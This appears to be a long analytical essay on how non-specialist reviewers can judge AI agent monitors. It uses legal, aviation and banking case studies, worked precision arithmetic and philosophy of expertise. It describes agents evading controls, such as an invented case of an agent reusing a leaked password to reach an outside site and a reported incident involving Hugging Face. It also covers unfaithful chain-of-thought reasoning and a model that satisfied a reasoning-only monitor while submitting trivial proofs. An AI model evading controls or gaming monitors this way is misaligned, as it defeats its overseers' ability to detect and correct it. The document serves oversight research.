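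Campaigners also tried to change the law through a bill on victims and courts. An amendment in February 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, would have restored the 1984 rule. A more flexible version in March would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew this version on 10 March after meetings with the minister, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, got the impression at one meeting that the minister would act through the rules of criminal procedure instead. He asked what would happen in the civil courts, and complained that this route left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place.

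Arbuthnot also read out comparisons with other countries that the minister had sent him. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict authentication process set by statute. He said that criminal justice still functioned in those countries. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026), without either amendment. A defendant in England must therefore still find some evidence of a fault before the prosecution has to prove that the computer was working.

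### The certification of the 737 MAX

Unlike Misra's jury, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had its own engineers and the legal power to refuse approval. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes then crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

Both accidents involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the aircraft's nose down when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. DW reported that investigators suspected MCAS had acted on false readings from a single faulty sensor. In its later review, the FAA (2022) listed this reliance on one sensor among the safety issues. It also listed MCAS's authority over the trim (how far it could move the tail surface that helps hold the nose level) and the way MCAS reset itself and repeated its commands, which meant it could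 push the nose down again after a pilot had pulled it up.

Before the crashes, the FAA judged MCAS mainly from documents, including Boeing's assessments of what each failure would do to the aircraft and its assumptions about how pilots would respond. The FAA had also authorised Boeing employees to make many of the approvals on its behalf. Such delegation is common among aviation authorities because manufacturers employ many of the people who understand the designs.

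The fullest official review of the process is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The review team's 28 members, led by a former head of the US accident investigation board, came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. None of the FAA members had worked on the certification. The team spent two weeks going through compliance documents at Boeing and found no evaluation of MCAS as one complete function. The material on MCAS was extensive and scattered, which made it hard to establish whether the design complied with the rules.

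The documents also no longer matched the design. Boeing first developed MCAS for certain high-speed turns and then adapted it for low speeds, which made a relatively benign system much more aggressive. Boeing did not consistently update its safety assessments to reflect this, and nobody identified the extra work that the changes might give pilots. According to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*, Boeing's submitted description lacked full details of when MCAS would activate and how far it could push the nose down. Because MCAS was removed from the draft flight crew manual, the FAA board that assessed pilot training was not fully aware of the function.

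The Joint Authorities Technical Review found gaps in technical knowledge. Some engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had limited experience with key parts of the programme, and the agency had very few specialists in how people interact with machines. Test pilots who work on certification and pilots who evaluate airline operations may also know little about each other's work. Security and alignment staff may likewise each understand only part of an AI incident. A more experienced FAA engineer would probably have asked how many sensors MCAS used and how far it could move the tail. But an engineer who looked up the answer in an outdated document would have been reassured, perhaps more than a colleague who never asked.

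Too few FAA specialists took part, and the reviewers thought staff shortages may have been one reason. They also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made decisions for the FAA. They still thought delegation could work if the regulator stays involved enough to make an independent assessment, which the FAA could not do for MCAS.

The reviewers were cautious about Boeing's motives. In their covering letter, they ask whether inadequate communication was partly responsible but do not answer. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* is harsher, with sections on conflicts of interest and on what it calls a plan to downplay MCAS. The practical result for the FAA's engineers was similar whether Boeing withheld the information or merely failed to pass it on. The remedy would differ, because better forms and meetings can fix poor communication but will do little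 about a company that does not want the regulator to know.

More checking against the existing rules would not necessarily have caught the problem, because the FAA had followed its procedure for modified versions of older aircraft. The reviewers thought this procedure worked well enough for individual changes, but it did not require anyone to analyse how all the changes interacted across the whole aircraft.

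The first crash drew wider attention to MCAS, but the aircraft kept flying. Nine days later, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual that gave crews a procedure to follow if the horizontal stabiliser moved when it should not. Pilots still had to recognise the problem and respond in time. The FAA grounded the aircraft in the United States only after the second crash, four months later. The reviewers recommended that the agency re-examine how it decides on interim action after a fatal accident. The FAA had also asked them to consider whether the design was suitable for maintenance, but they said they made no finding because they had no maintenance specialists.

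### U.S. Bank's alert caps

At U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, the staff who ran transaction monitoring understood its main weakness and measured it for years. US law requires banks to report suspicious transactions to the government. From 2004, the bank used a program called Searchspace to select transactions for its investigators to examine, just as an AI monitor selects transcripts for an engineer.

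U.S. Bank ran 22 searches for suspicious patterns and capped the number of alerts from the six that produced the most. It based the caps on how many investigators it employed, according to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency. As late as 2012, the bank had 30 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets. Another rule stopped these searches from producing a new alert on any account that had already had one in the previous 90 days, however suspicious it looked. A limited check of three searches in 2013 found that this rule alone had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth pursuing.

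From 2007 to April 2012, staff tested the caps by asking investigators to review a sample of transactions that had just missed the cut-off. If a cut-off is in the right place, few of these transactions should need reporting. In November 2011, staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed this way over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* gives a range of more than 25% to as much as 80% for the tests.

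The samples came from just below the cut-off, where suspicious transactions are likely to be most common, so the same rate of one in two can't be assumed for everything the bank ignored. When the bank later re-examined six-month periods of past activity, it generated 24,179 new alerts and filed 2,121 late reports, or about one report for every eleven alerts. This suggests removing the caps altogether would have created a lot of fruitless work, but it doesn't excuse leaving the cut-off where it was when half the cases just below it needed reporting.

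Employees asked to lower the thresholds, but the bank ended the tests instead. It kept the caps because they let it employ fewer people. In 2009, the anti-money-laundering officer had warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin", and that a regulator could easily argue that the bank should investigate more alerts in response to the tests. Both officers understood the problem well enough, as would almost anyone who had heard the 50% figure.

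The outside reviewer was the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator. It had told the bank more than once not to base its monitoring on staffing levels, so its examiners evidently knew what to look for. But bank officials hid the caps from them. One employee left any mention of limited resources out of a meeting's minutes, fearing the OCC would disapprove. When new managers took over the programme in 2012, their predecessors assured them that regulators knew about the practice and had at least tacitly approved it.

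The chief executive also got an edited version. In 2013, employees prepared slides for him that described the caps as manipulation of the system's output and warned of missed reports and fines. The chief compliance officer removed the references to caps and added favourable material. Expertise in statistics would not have helped the chief executive learn more from the edited slides.

An independent check of Searchspace might have overcome this problem. The OCC had recommended one after finding in 2010 that the person who had validated the system was also responsible for running it. The bank kept much the same arrangement. The system's manager wrote the later validations and asked a colleague to read them and sign that they made sense. The manager told the colleague that a proper outside review would cost at least "tens of thousands" of dollars, and that the colleague was "sufficient" until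 a regulator forced the bank to pay for one.

By 2014, an outside consultant had sampled 68 accounts below the limits and found 26, or 38%, with unusual activity it could not reasonably explain. The OCC issued a formal order in 2015, and the bank's review of past activity eventually identified more than $700 million in suspicious transactions it had failed to report on time. Some of these came from other gaps in its monitoring, but the suppressed alerts accounted for 1,528 of the 2,121 late reports.

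In February 2018, the bank and its parent company agreed to pay $613 million in total, according to MPR News' *U.S. Bank fined $613M for charges relating to money laundering protections* (2018). The Federal Reserve's announcement (2018) lists penalties of $528 million, $75 million and $185 million, but these overlap. The $528 million settlement with prosecutors included the OCC's $75 million penalty, and FinCEN agreed to accept $70 million in new money towards its $185 million penalty. The Federal Reserve's fine made up the remaining $15 million.

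In March 2020 FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. Subordinates and regulators had warned him about the caps. Fines on individuals are one of the few remedies aimed directly at incentives, but this one came roughly six years after the bank stopped using the caps.

Of the three cases, U.S. Bank offers the least support for the idea that reviewers mainly need more technical training. Its investigators were short of time because managers chose not to hire more of them. The regulator and the chief executive lacked information because managers kept it from them. Training might still have led someone to ask for the results of the below-threshold tests by name. That request would have been hard to deflect, since compliance staff generally volunteered nothing but did respond to specific questions.

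### The trouble with choosing failures

Cases chosen because they went wrong cannot show how often the same arrangements work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that US airlines had suffered only one passenger death in more than ten years, under a certification system that also relied on delegation. Nobody has counted the criminal trials in which courts correctly presumed that a computer was working. Without such figures, we cannot say how much delegation or the presumption raises the risk of a serious mistake.

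Several things were also wrong at once in each case. Misra's expert lacked records and time, while the prosecution's expert lacked independence. The claim that disclosure mattered most rests on a judgement about what would have happened if Misra's expert had received the logs. The 2019 hearing supports that judgement but does not prove it. Hindsight also makes it harder to judge what mattered. Investigators who search a large organisation's files after a disaster will usually find a memo in which someone complains of too few staff, but they would probably find similar memos at organisations that have had no disaster.

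The selection of cases may make ignorance look less important than it is. Investigators can prove that someone hid a fact if they find a doctored slide or an incriminating email, but a reviewer who misunderstands an accurate report leaves no such evidence. If nothing visibly goes wrong afterwards, nobody opens an inquiry.

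## What theory says a reviewer needs to know

A reviewer can misread an accurate report, especially when it gives a monitor's error rates. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a week, and 100 of them contain a real incident. Its monitor has a recall of 90%, so it raises an alert on 90 of those 100. It also has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, so it raises an alert on about 5,000 harmless sessions. Fewer than 2% of the alerts are therefore real, though an executive who hears the two rates might reasonably think that most are.

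About 1.8% of the monitor's alerts are real, a share known as its precision. The monitor flags one in 200 of the 999,900 harmless sessions, which produces about 5,000 false alerts. With the 90 real ones, the total is roughly 5,090. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take about 850 hours a week, which is full-time work for 21 people.

Precision is low because real incidents are so rare. The general formula is:

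precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ [(base rate × recall) + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

The base rate here is one session in 10,000. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors for AI agents, uses the same formula to estimate precision at a realistic base rate.

Likelihood ratios give the result more quickly. An alert has a 90% chance of appearing if the incident is real and a 0.5% chance if it isn't, so its likelihood ratio is 180. Before the alert, the odds that a given session contained an incident were about 1 to 10,000. Multiplying by 180 gives odds of 180 to 10,000, or a probability of about 1.8%. The alert is strong evidence, but an incident is still unlikely because incidents are so rare. This rule can be taught in an afternoon, though it would take experiments to find out whether people reason this way unprompted.

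The false-alarm rate may also be higher than 0.5%. *AgentForesight* (2026) measured how often AI auditors raised an alarm on agent runs that contained no failure. A small model trained for the job raised one on 2.4% of those runs, and general-purpose models on 43% to 98%. At 2.4%, the company in the example would get nearly 24,000 alerts a week. These auditors were looking for early signs that a team of agents would fail at its task, which may be harder than spotting a break-in.

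A detector can look much better than this in a test where failures are common. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), one detector achieved a precision of 97% to 99% when 87% of the test runs were failures. With a recall of 63% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, its precision would be 25% if one run in 20 failed, 6% if one in 100 did, and about 0.06% at the example's rate of one in 10,000.

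The same paper advises companies to set the threshold by how many alerts their staff can handle. U.S. Bank did that, and it left hundreds of millions of dollars in suspicious transactions unreported. The advice is sound only if the company also samples what falls below the threshold and hires more people when the sample turns up incidents.

### Which figures to ask for

A reviewer needs the monitor's error rates at the threshold the company uses. Researchers often quote a summary score called AUROC instead, which measures how well a monitor ranks bad sessions above good ones. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) objects that this score includes many thresholds that no company would set.

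A reviewer also needs to know whether a false-alarm rate is per call or per episode. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a data-leak detector with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per agent call. An agent makes many calls in an episode, and 59% of episodes got at least one flag. A manager who read the 5% as a rate per episode would expect far fewer interruptions.

Error rates also go out of date. *CURA* (2026) found that a monitor's false-alarm rate tripled when the agents ran on a more advanced model and the threshold stayed the same. In the example, that would cut the likelihood ratio from 180 to 60 and the precision to 0.6%. A company that replaces its agents' model every few months should measure these rates again each time.

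The base rate is the hardest figure to get, because nobody knows how many incidents the monitor missed. With 1,000 real incidents a week instead of 100, precision would be about 15%, and with ten it would be 0.2%. Staff reading sessions at random would have to spend nearly 1,700 hours reading about 10,000 of them to expect to find one incident. Sampling just below the threshold, as U.S. Bank's staff did, takes much less time, but it will not find incidents that the monitor scores near zero.

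All of these figures rest on the assumption that people agree on what a real incident is. Raters of agents' behaviour for *PreAct-Bench* had an agreement score of 0.469, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### When a second monitor agrees

One remedy for false alarms is to pass every alert to a second monitor and have people review only the alerts it also flags. Suppose the second monitor has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, both worse than the first monitor's. It can still greatly reduce false alarms if its errors differ from the first monitor's.

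| Alerts that reach people | Real incidents | False alarms | Precision | Weekly review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 850 hours |
| Both monitors, independent errors | 72 | 100 | 42% | 29 hours |
| Both monitors, second repeats half the first's false alarms | 72 | 2,500 | 3% | 430 hours |

If the errors are independent, the second monitor flags only 2% of the first one's false alarms. Its agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 80 to 2, or 40. If it instead flags half of them, the ratio is 80 to 50, or 1.6, and its agreement is very weak evidence.

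The supplier could truthfully quote a false-alarm rate of 2% in both cases. On its own, the second monitor would flag about 20,000 of the million sessions, and these could include 100 or 2,500 of the first monitor's mistakes. To find out which, somebody has to run both monitors on the same sessions and compare their errors.

Studies of language models as judges suggest that judges' errors are unlikely to be independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The standard formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of n judges is n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × 0.39], which gives 2.2 for nine judges. By the same formula, adding more judges of this kind could not raise the number above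 about 2.6.

A different or better judge may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. A company that buys a more accurate second monitor may therefore get a less independent check.

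*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) attributes much of the overlap in judges' errors to items that are hard for every judge. This is a problem for incident review because the cases that reach senior people tend to be hard. However, 25 to 100 reliably labelled cases were enough for the paper's method of correcting for shared errors. The judges in these studies marked text or answered questions, so the errors of monitors that watch agents may overlap more or less.

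Before AI monitors existed, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts* (2001) how much a second expert's agreement should add for a listener who can't judge the subject. Suppose expert X believes a claim and expert Y agrees. The listener should multiply the odds that the claim is true by the chance that Y would agree with X if it were true, divided by the chance that Y would agree with X if it were false. In the limiting case, Y is just as likely to follow X either way, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing.

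Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y can be one without always agreeing with X. If Y agrees 40% of the time, regardless of whether X is right, Y's agreement adds no evidence. In the example, the second monitor would be a non-discriminating reflector if it repeated 80% of the first one's false alarms, because it also confirms 80% of the real incidents. Similarly, if an executive, a lawyer and a director have all read the same one-page summary and agree with it, a regulator should count their agreement as roughly one opinion.

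### When no alert comes

The absence of alerts from a monitor is weaker evidence than it seems that no incident occurred. Suppose a monitor covers 80% of a company's agent activity and catches 90% of the incidents within that activity. A single incident then has a 72% chance (0.8 × 0.9) of raising an alert and a 28% chance of going unnoticed.

A regulator who has heard a complaint about a run might think it equally likely that the agent misbehaved or didn't. After learning that the run raised no alert, the regulator should lower the chance of misbehaviour from 50% to about 22%. If the company confirms that the monitor was connected to that run, the chance falls to about 9%. If the monitor was not connected, it returns to 50%. Asking whether the monitor was connected takes one sentence and no technical training.

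The 72% figure also depends on the assumption that incidents are as common in monitored activity as elsewhere. They probably weren't at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, because the attack on Hugging Face came from research work, which the company monitored only lightly at the time.

Some monitors raise no alerts because of how their makers set them. *PrefixGuard* (2026) set alert thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% of successful runs. In 25 of 48 trials, the monitor raised no alerts, however badly the agents did. So many successful runs had reached the highest risk level that alerting even at that level would have exceeded the 10% limit. A risk officer who looked only at the alert count could not have told whether the agents had failed.

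### What a chain of thought can prove

By the same arithmetic, finding a plan to evade a control in an agent's written reasoning can be strong evidence of intent, but finding none is usually only weak evidence of innocence. For illustration, suppose that 40% of agents that deliberately evade a control write down a plan to do so, and that 1% of agents that don't evade it write something that looks like such a plan, perhaps while considering the idea and rejecting it. Finding a plan then multiplies the odds of deliberate evasion by 40. Finding none multiplies them by only about 0.6, so a reviewer who started at 50% should still put the chance at 38%.

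*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites several studies in which a model's written reasoning left out what it acted on, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). Written reasoning can degrade in several ways, and no single test detects them all, so the paper asks developers to publish results from a set of tests, each aimed at a particular failure, instead of one headline score. It also notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra suggested that the model's reasoning was less faithful in some scenarios than its predecessor's. Reviewers who learned to trust one model's reasoning shouldn't assume that they can trust the next model's.

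The best argument for relying on a chain of thought is that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning. A model that cannot plan a long intrusion without notes has to put the plan where a monitor can read it. In 2025 Emmons and colleagues argued that models struggle to evade monitors when the task requires written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) disputes how much protection this gives. The case for relying on a chain of thought is weakest for easy acts. Using a password left in a file takes almost no planning, so an agent has little need to write down its reasons.

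Even when a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects what it is doing, a reader may find that reasoning too difficult to judge. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats this as a separate problem that needs its own tests. In its security experiment, a jury of language models had trouble judging the reasoning even though it could see the reference answer. The researchers accept that human specialists or better tools might have succeeded. A lawyer might understand every sentence of the same text and still be unable to tell whether the reasoning was sound.

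A model can reason soundly and still act badly. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) describes a model that had to translate mathematical problems into formal code and was rewarded in training for satisfying a monitor that read only its reasoning. In one case, the model named the right inequality and cited the relevant lemma, then submitted three trivial statements without proofs. The monitor passed it. Directors who see only quotations from an agent's reasoning have the same limited view as that monitor.

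A chain of thought is most useful as a source of claims to check against other records. If an agent writes that it found a password in a certain file, the system logs may show whether and when it opened that file. If it writes that it believed outside access was allowed, the transcript will show what its instructions were. The agent's intent is harder to check, and specialists often disagree about it.

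### Choosing between two specialists

In the invented overnight case, the network logs prove that the agent used an old password to reach an outside website. The security engineer and the alignment researcher disagree about why, and a risk officer who specialises in neither field has to decide who is right. The engineer thinks somebody left the password within reach and the agent used it without recognising a limit. The researcher thinks the agent knew the limit and looked for a way round it. If the engineer is right, the company can revoke the password and restart the test, but if the researcher is right, the agent may well find another route.

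Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem. The philosopher John Hardwig had described a layperson's reliance on an expert as necessarily blind. Goldman replied that a layperson who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have reason to think they are good. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, assessments of the experts' competence (including their credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

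The risk officer cannot assess some of what the two specialists say, such as the researcher's claim that a certain phrase is typical of models that know they are breaking a rule. Goldman calls such statements esoteric. Other statements are exoteric, such as the claim that the agent's instructions limited it to the internal server, which anyone can check by reading them. The officer can also watch how the argument goes. If the researcher answers each of the engineer's points and the engineer has no answer to the researcher's, that is some sign that the researcher has greater expertise. Goldman warns against giving much weight to quick, polished delivery, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also speak that way.

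When two specialists disagree, colleagues' agreement with one of them counts only if they reached it at least partly independently, for instance by reading the transcript before hearing either specialist's opinion. Credentials help less, because both specialists may be highly qualified in different subjects.

Evidence about an expert's interests is often easier for a layperson to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In the overnight case, the company employs both specialists and presumably wants its test finished, so the engineer's reading suits the company. The researcher is arguing against the employer's interest and deserves slightly more credence for that. But researchers may also have an interest in making their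 subject look important, and Goldman concedes that an outsider will find it hard to detect a bias shared by a whole field.

Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best evidence of expertise. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Few people today can tell whether it is true, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see. Someone who keeps making such predictions correctly must know something, even if nobody else understands the method. In incident review, though, there is often no later event that shows whether an alert was rightly closed. Seeded cases, whose answers the company knows in advance, are one way to build a track record despite this.

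The risk officer can also ask the engineer and the researcher for predictions that bear on their dispute. Suppose the company reruns the agent in a sealed copy of the system, with a different password left where the agent can find it and a clear reminder that outside access is forbidden. The engineer predicts that the agent will break the rule in one run out of ten, and the researcher predicts five out of ten. If the agent breaks the rule on the first run, the result favours the researcher by five to one. If it obeys, the result favours the engineer by nine to five. The officer can't judge the dispute directly, but anyone can read the outcome of the run from a log. The method is imperfect because an agent may behave differently if it recognises a test.

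One objection to Goldman is that using his evidence well already takes some expertise. The risk officer has to know that experience with server intrusions doesn't qualify someone to interpret a model's reasoning, and recognise which predictions would distinguish the two explanations. A later definition may suit reviewers better. *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* describes a view, which it traces partly to Goldman's later work, that an expert is someone who can help laypeople understand. By that standard, a skilled engineer who can't explain an incident to the board has little expertise for the board's purposes.

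### Brewer's coin toss

The legal scholar Scott Brewer was more pessimistic. His *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998) considers how judges and jurors without scientific training might choose between opposing experts. They can't assess the science themselves, and general rules of reasoning, such as watching for self-contradiction, catch only the most obvious errors. A persuasive manner is no sign that an expert is right. Credentials mean little to someone who doesn't know which institutions to trust, and opposing experts' credentials are often equally good. Brewer concluded that when sincere experts with similar credentials disagree, a non-expert will on average do no better than a coin toss.

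Brewer objects on grounds of legitimacy as well as accuracy. A court that tossed a coin to decide whether a traffic light was red would be right about half the time, but nobody would accept its verdicts. He argues that the same is true of a court that picks between scientists without a rational basis. He would give such decisions to people with both legal authority and scientific training.

For an AI company, this would mean giving the final decision to someone with technical training. That would help, but one person may not know both of the technical subjects involved in the overnight case. The staff who let OpenAI's test continue in June 2026 had technical training.

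Beecher-Monas (2000) is more hopeful and offers heuristics judges can use to assess scientific evidence. In the overnight case, a similar heuristic would be to ask what the agent had read before it acted. Faigman, in *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy*, accepts that judges are poor at mathematics and science and proposes bringing peer review into the courts. A company could send the disputed transcript to outside specialists, as long as they get more than the excerpts one side chose.

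In *The Consensus Rule*, Cheng proposes that judges and juries ask what the relevant expert community believes instead of deciding for themselves who is right. No expert community has a view on one company's overnight alert, but specialists broadly accept some general points that bear on it, such as that an AI's clean reasoning does not prove its innocence. A risk officer can defer to specialists on those points while checking the particular facts.

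Brewer's argument also matters less for urgent decisions, because the risk officer can act without knowing who is right. If the two explanations are equally likely, pausing makes sense whenever a repeat of the break-in would do more than twice as much harm as the delay. OpenAI's 30-minute rule works much the same way. This approach doesn't help the officer decide what to tell a regulator, or whether revoking the password has removed the cause. For those decisions, the officer needs to understand the dispute or rely on someone who does.

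### Educating the reviewer or deferring to the expert

In a 1993 article, the American legal scholars Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller described a choice between experts teaching the people who decide enough to follow the evidence, and those people deferring to an expert's judgement without following it. *Expertise and the Daubert Decision* (Allen, 1994) developed the distinction further. Allen considers deference irrational or at best arbitrary when experts disagree, because a person who doesn't understand the subject has no good basis for deciding whom to defer to.

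Allen (2015) agrees with Brewer up to this point, but he thinks the problem is much easier to solve. *A Note To My Philosophical Friends About Expertise And Legal Systems* argues that judges and jurors lack information, not ability. They need to learn enough to deliberate about one case, which is far less than a whole field. Not everyone on a panel has to understand everything, as long as the panel does collectively. Teaching judges and jurors would be expensive, but Allen knows of no case that has gone to court in which it would have been impossible.

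Allen and Brewer therefore disagree about how much a reviewer has to learn. For the overnight case, Allen's answer seems closer to the truth. The risk officer would need to know what instructions the agent had, when it read them, what else it tried first, how reliable its written reasoning is and how often similar agents have done the same thing. The two specialists could probably explain most of this in a morning. They couldn't do it in the 30 minutes before someone has to decide whether to pause, so it makes more sense for the officer to defer to them at that stage and learn the details afterwards.

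Allen also expects explanation to expose bad experts, because false claims are harder to explain clearly. This is the least convincing part of his case. The engineer's story about a password left lying around is easy to follow and may be wrong. At Seema Misra's trial, the prosecution likewise gave the jury a clear account of why Horizon was reliable.

Education also works better when both sides teach, but a board usually hears only from the company's own staff. Even American federal courts require education only in part. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court told trial judges to examine the basis of expert evidence before admitting it, but didn't require the parties to explain that basis to jurors. Allen thinks this may be defensible in court, where the parties can choose how to present their cases. A regulator, however, doesn't control what a company chooses to explain.

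### Learning the language without doing the work

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to understand a specialism without being able to practise it. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* describes it as fluency in the specialists' language. A person with this expertise could follow the argument between the engineer and the researcher, and ask the questions either might ask, without being able to build a monitor or reconstruct an intrusion.

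Collins tested the idea on himself. He had been studying the physicists who look for gravitational waves since 1972, when he began visiting their laboratories to interview them (Collins, 2016, *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*). In the mid-2000s he passed a test of whether he could be mistaken for one of them. In the test, which resembles Alan Turing's proposal for machines, an expert questions several people and tries to tell from their answers which are real specialists.

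In a later, more demanding version, a professor of gravitational wave physics set eight technical questions, and Collins answered them alongside gravitational wave physicists, other physicists and other sociologists. Collins scored about as well as the gravitational wave physicists and much better than the other groups. He also marked everyone's answers, and his marks were much closer to those given by the gravitational wave physicists than the other groups' marks were. The marking result is more relevant to reviewers because their job is to judge other people's explanations.

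This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one man with more than forty years of contact. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, argues that people acquire expertise through socialisation within expert communities. Collins and Evans also argue that reading the technical literature is not enough, because specialists never write down much of what they know. If so, a short course will not make a risk officer fluent. Regularly attending the meetings where engineers argue about alerts might do more, though nobody has shown how many months it would take. The officer would also have to learn the languages of security and alignment, which are both changing quickly.

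Fluency may not be enough either. Eight questions about physics do not test whether someone would notice a gap in a log or an important omission from an excerpt. Fluent reviewers may be easier to mislead if engineers stop explaining things to them. A company could still adapt the test cheaply by having its risk officer and several engineers write separate assessments of an old incident. If another engineer can easily pick out the risk officer's assessment, that engineer's reasons would show what the officer still has to learn.

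## Experiments on judges and jurors weighing scientific evidence

Brewer thought that people without scientific training could do no better than toss a coin when experts disagree, while Allen thought they could learn what they needed. Psychologists have tested how well such people evaluate scientific evidence. In a typical experiment, some participants read about a sound scientific study and others read about the same study with a flaw in its design. If both groups respond in the same way, the participants either missed the flaw or didn't know how it should affect their judgment.

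### Judges and lawyers

Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff ran an experiment with Florida judges, reported in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (2000). The judges read about a sexual harassment case in which a social psychologist wanted to testify about her own research on whether sexually suggestive material changed men's behaviour towards women at work. Some judges read a sound version of her study, and others read one of three flawed versions. The first had no control group, so nobody could know how the men would have behaved without seeing the material. The second had a confound, meaning another difference between the groups that could explain the result. In the third, a research assistant knew what result to expect and could have influenced it.

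All of these flaws could appear in an incident report. A company might state that an agent broke a rule in 8% of runs after a change to its training, without giving the rate before the change. It might revoke a password and install a newer model on the same day, then credit the revocation when the misbehaviour stops. The engineer who designed the fix might also decide which later transcripts count as misbehaviour.

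Of the judges who read the sound study, 17% would have admitted it, compared with 11% for the study with no control group, 17% for the confounded one and 24% for the one with the biased assistant. These differences were not statistically significant. Publication in a peer-reviewed journal made no difference either. The judges would have excluded most of the studies, sound or flawed, so a decision to admit one would have been almost no evidence of its quality.

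Judges with some scientific training rated the sound study higher than untrained judges did, and the confounded study lower. Training made no difference to ratings of the other two flawed versions. Kovera and McAuliff did not assign judges to training, so the trained judges may also have differed in other ways, such as in their interest in science.

Lawyers who read the same materials did no better, as Kovera recounts in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. Whichever version they read, 95% said they would ask the court to exclude the expert's testimony. That figure is weak evidence of what they believed, because a lawyer has good reason to oppose the other side's expert whatever the quality of the science. In their plans for cross-examination, which are more revealing, they rarely mentioned design flaws and questioned the design of the sound study as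 often as that of the flawed ones.

In a 2019 experiment by Kovera and a colleague, judges considered testimony based on either a reliable or an unreliable intelligence test. They were likely to admit the testimony in both cases. The judges in the earlier experiment had been stricter, but they also failed to separate good evidence from bad.

### Jurors

McAuliff, Kovera and Núñez (2009) gave people eligible for jury service a similar harassment case. In the expert's study, men saw either sexualised or ordinary advertisements, and then a woman interviewed them. In the version with no control group, every man saw the sexualised advertisements. In the confounded version, one woman interviewed all the men who had seen those advertisements and a different woman interviewed the rest. The mock jurors gave lower ratings to the study with no control group and to the expert who presented it. They rated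 the confounded version and a third flawed version about as highly as the sound study, and none of the flaws changed their verdicts.

*I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010) repeated the experiment with 223 people and a child abuse case, in which the defence expert had studied how suggestive questions affect children's memories. Again, participants rated only the study with no control group lower. The researchers also checked whether people had noticed the other flaws. In the confounded version, the expert asked one group misleading questions about minor details and the other group neutral questions about the main events. Of the participants who read this version, 86% correctly reported the difference. Of those who read the version with the biased assistant, 90% correctly reported that she knew the expected result. Most participants therefore knew the relevant fact but did not see why it mattered.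 OpenAI's responders were in a similar position in June 2026, when they knew that agents were exchanging messages and let the test continue.

Kovera's article lists missing control groups among the flaws that jurors fail to recognise. Jurors did miss this flaw in some experiments, but not in these two. In another experiment, the jurors who noticed a missing control group were mainly those who enjoy effortful thinking. The 2024 US government survey figures are consistent with these mixed results, since 60% of American adults could identify the value of a control group.

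People who can't judge a method may instead judge the person using it. In an experiment by Schweitzer, described by the National Institute of Justice, a forensic scientist's experience seemed to influence mock jurors more than whether the technique had scientific validation, though it did not seem to affect their verdicts. An experienced engineer may likewise reassure a board about an untested monitor.

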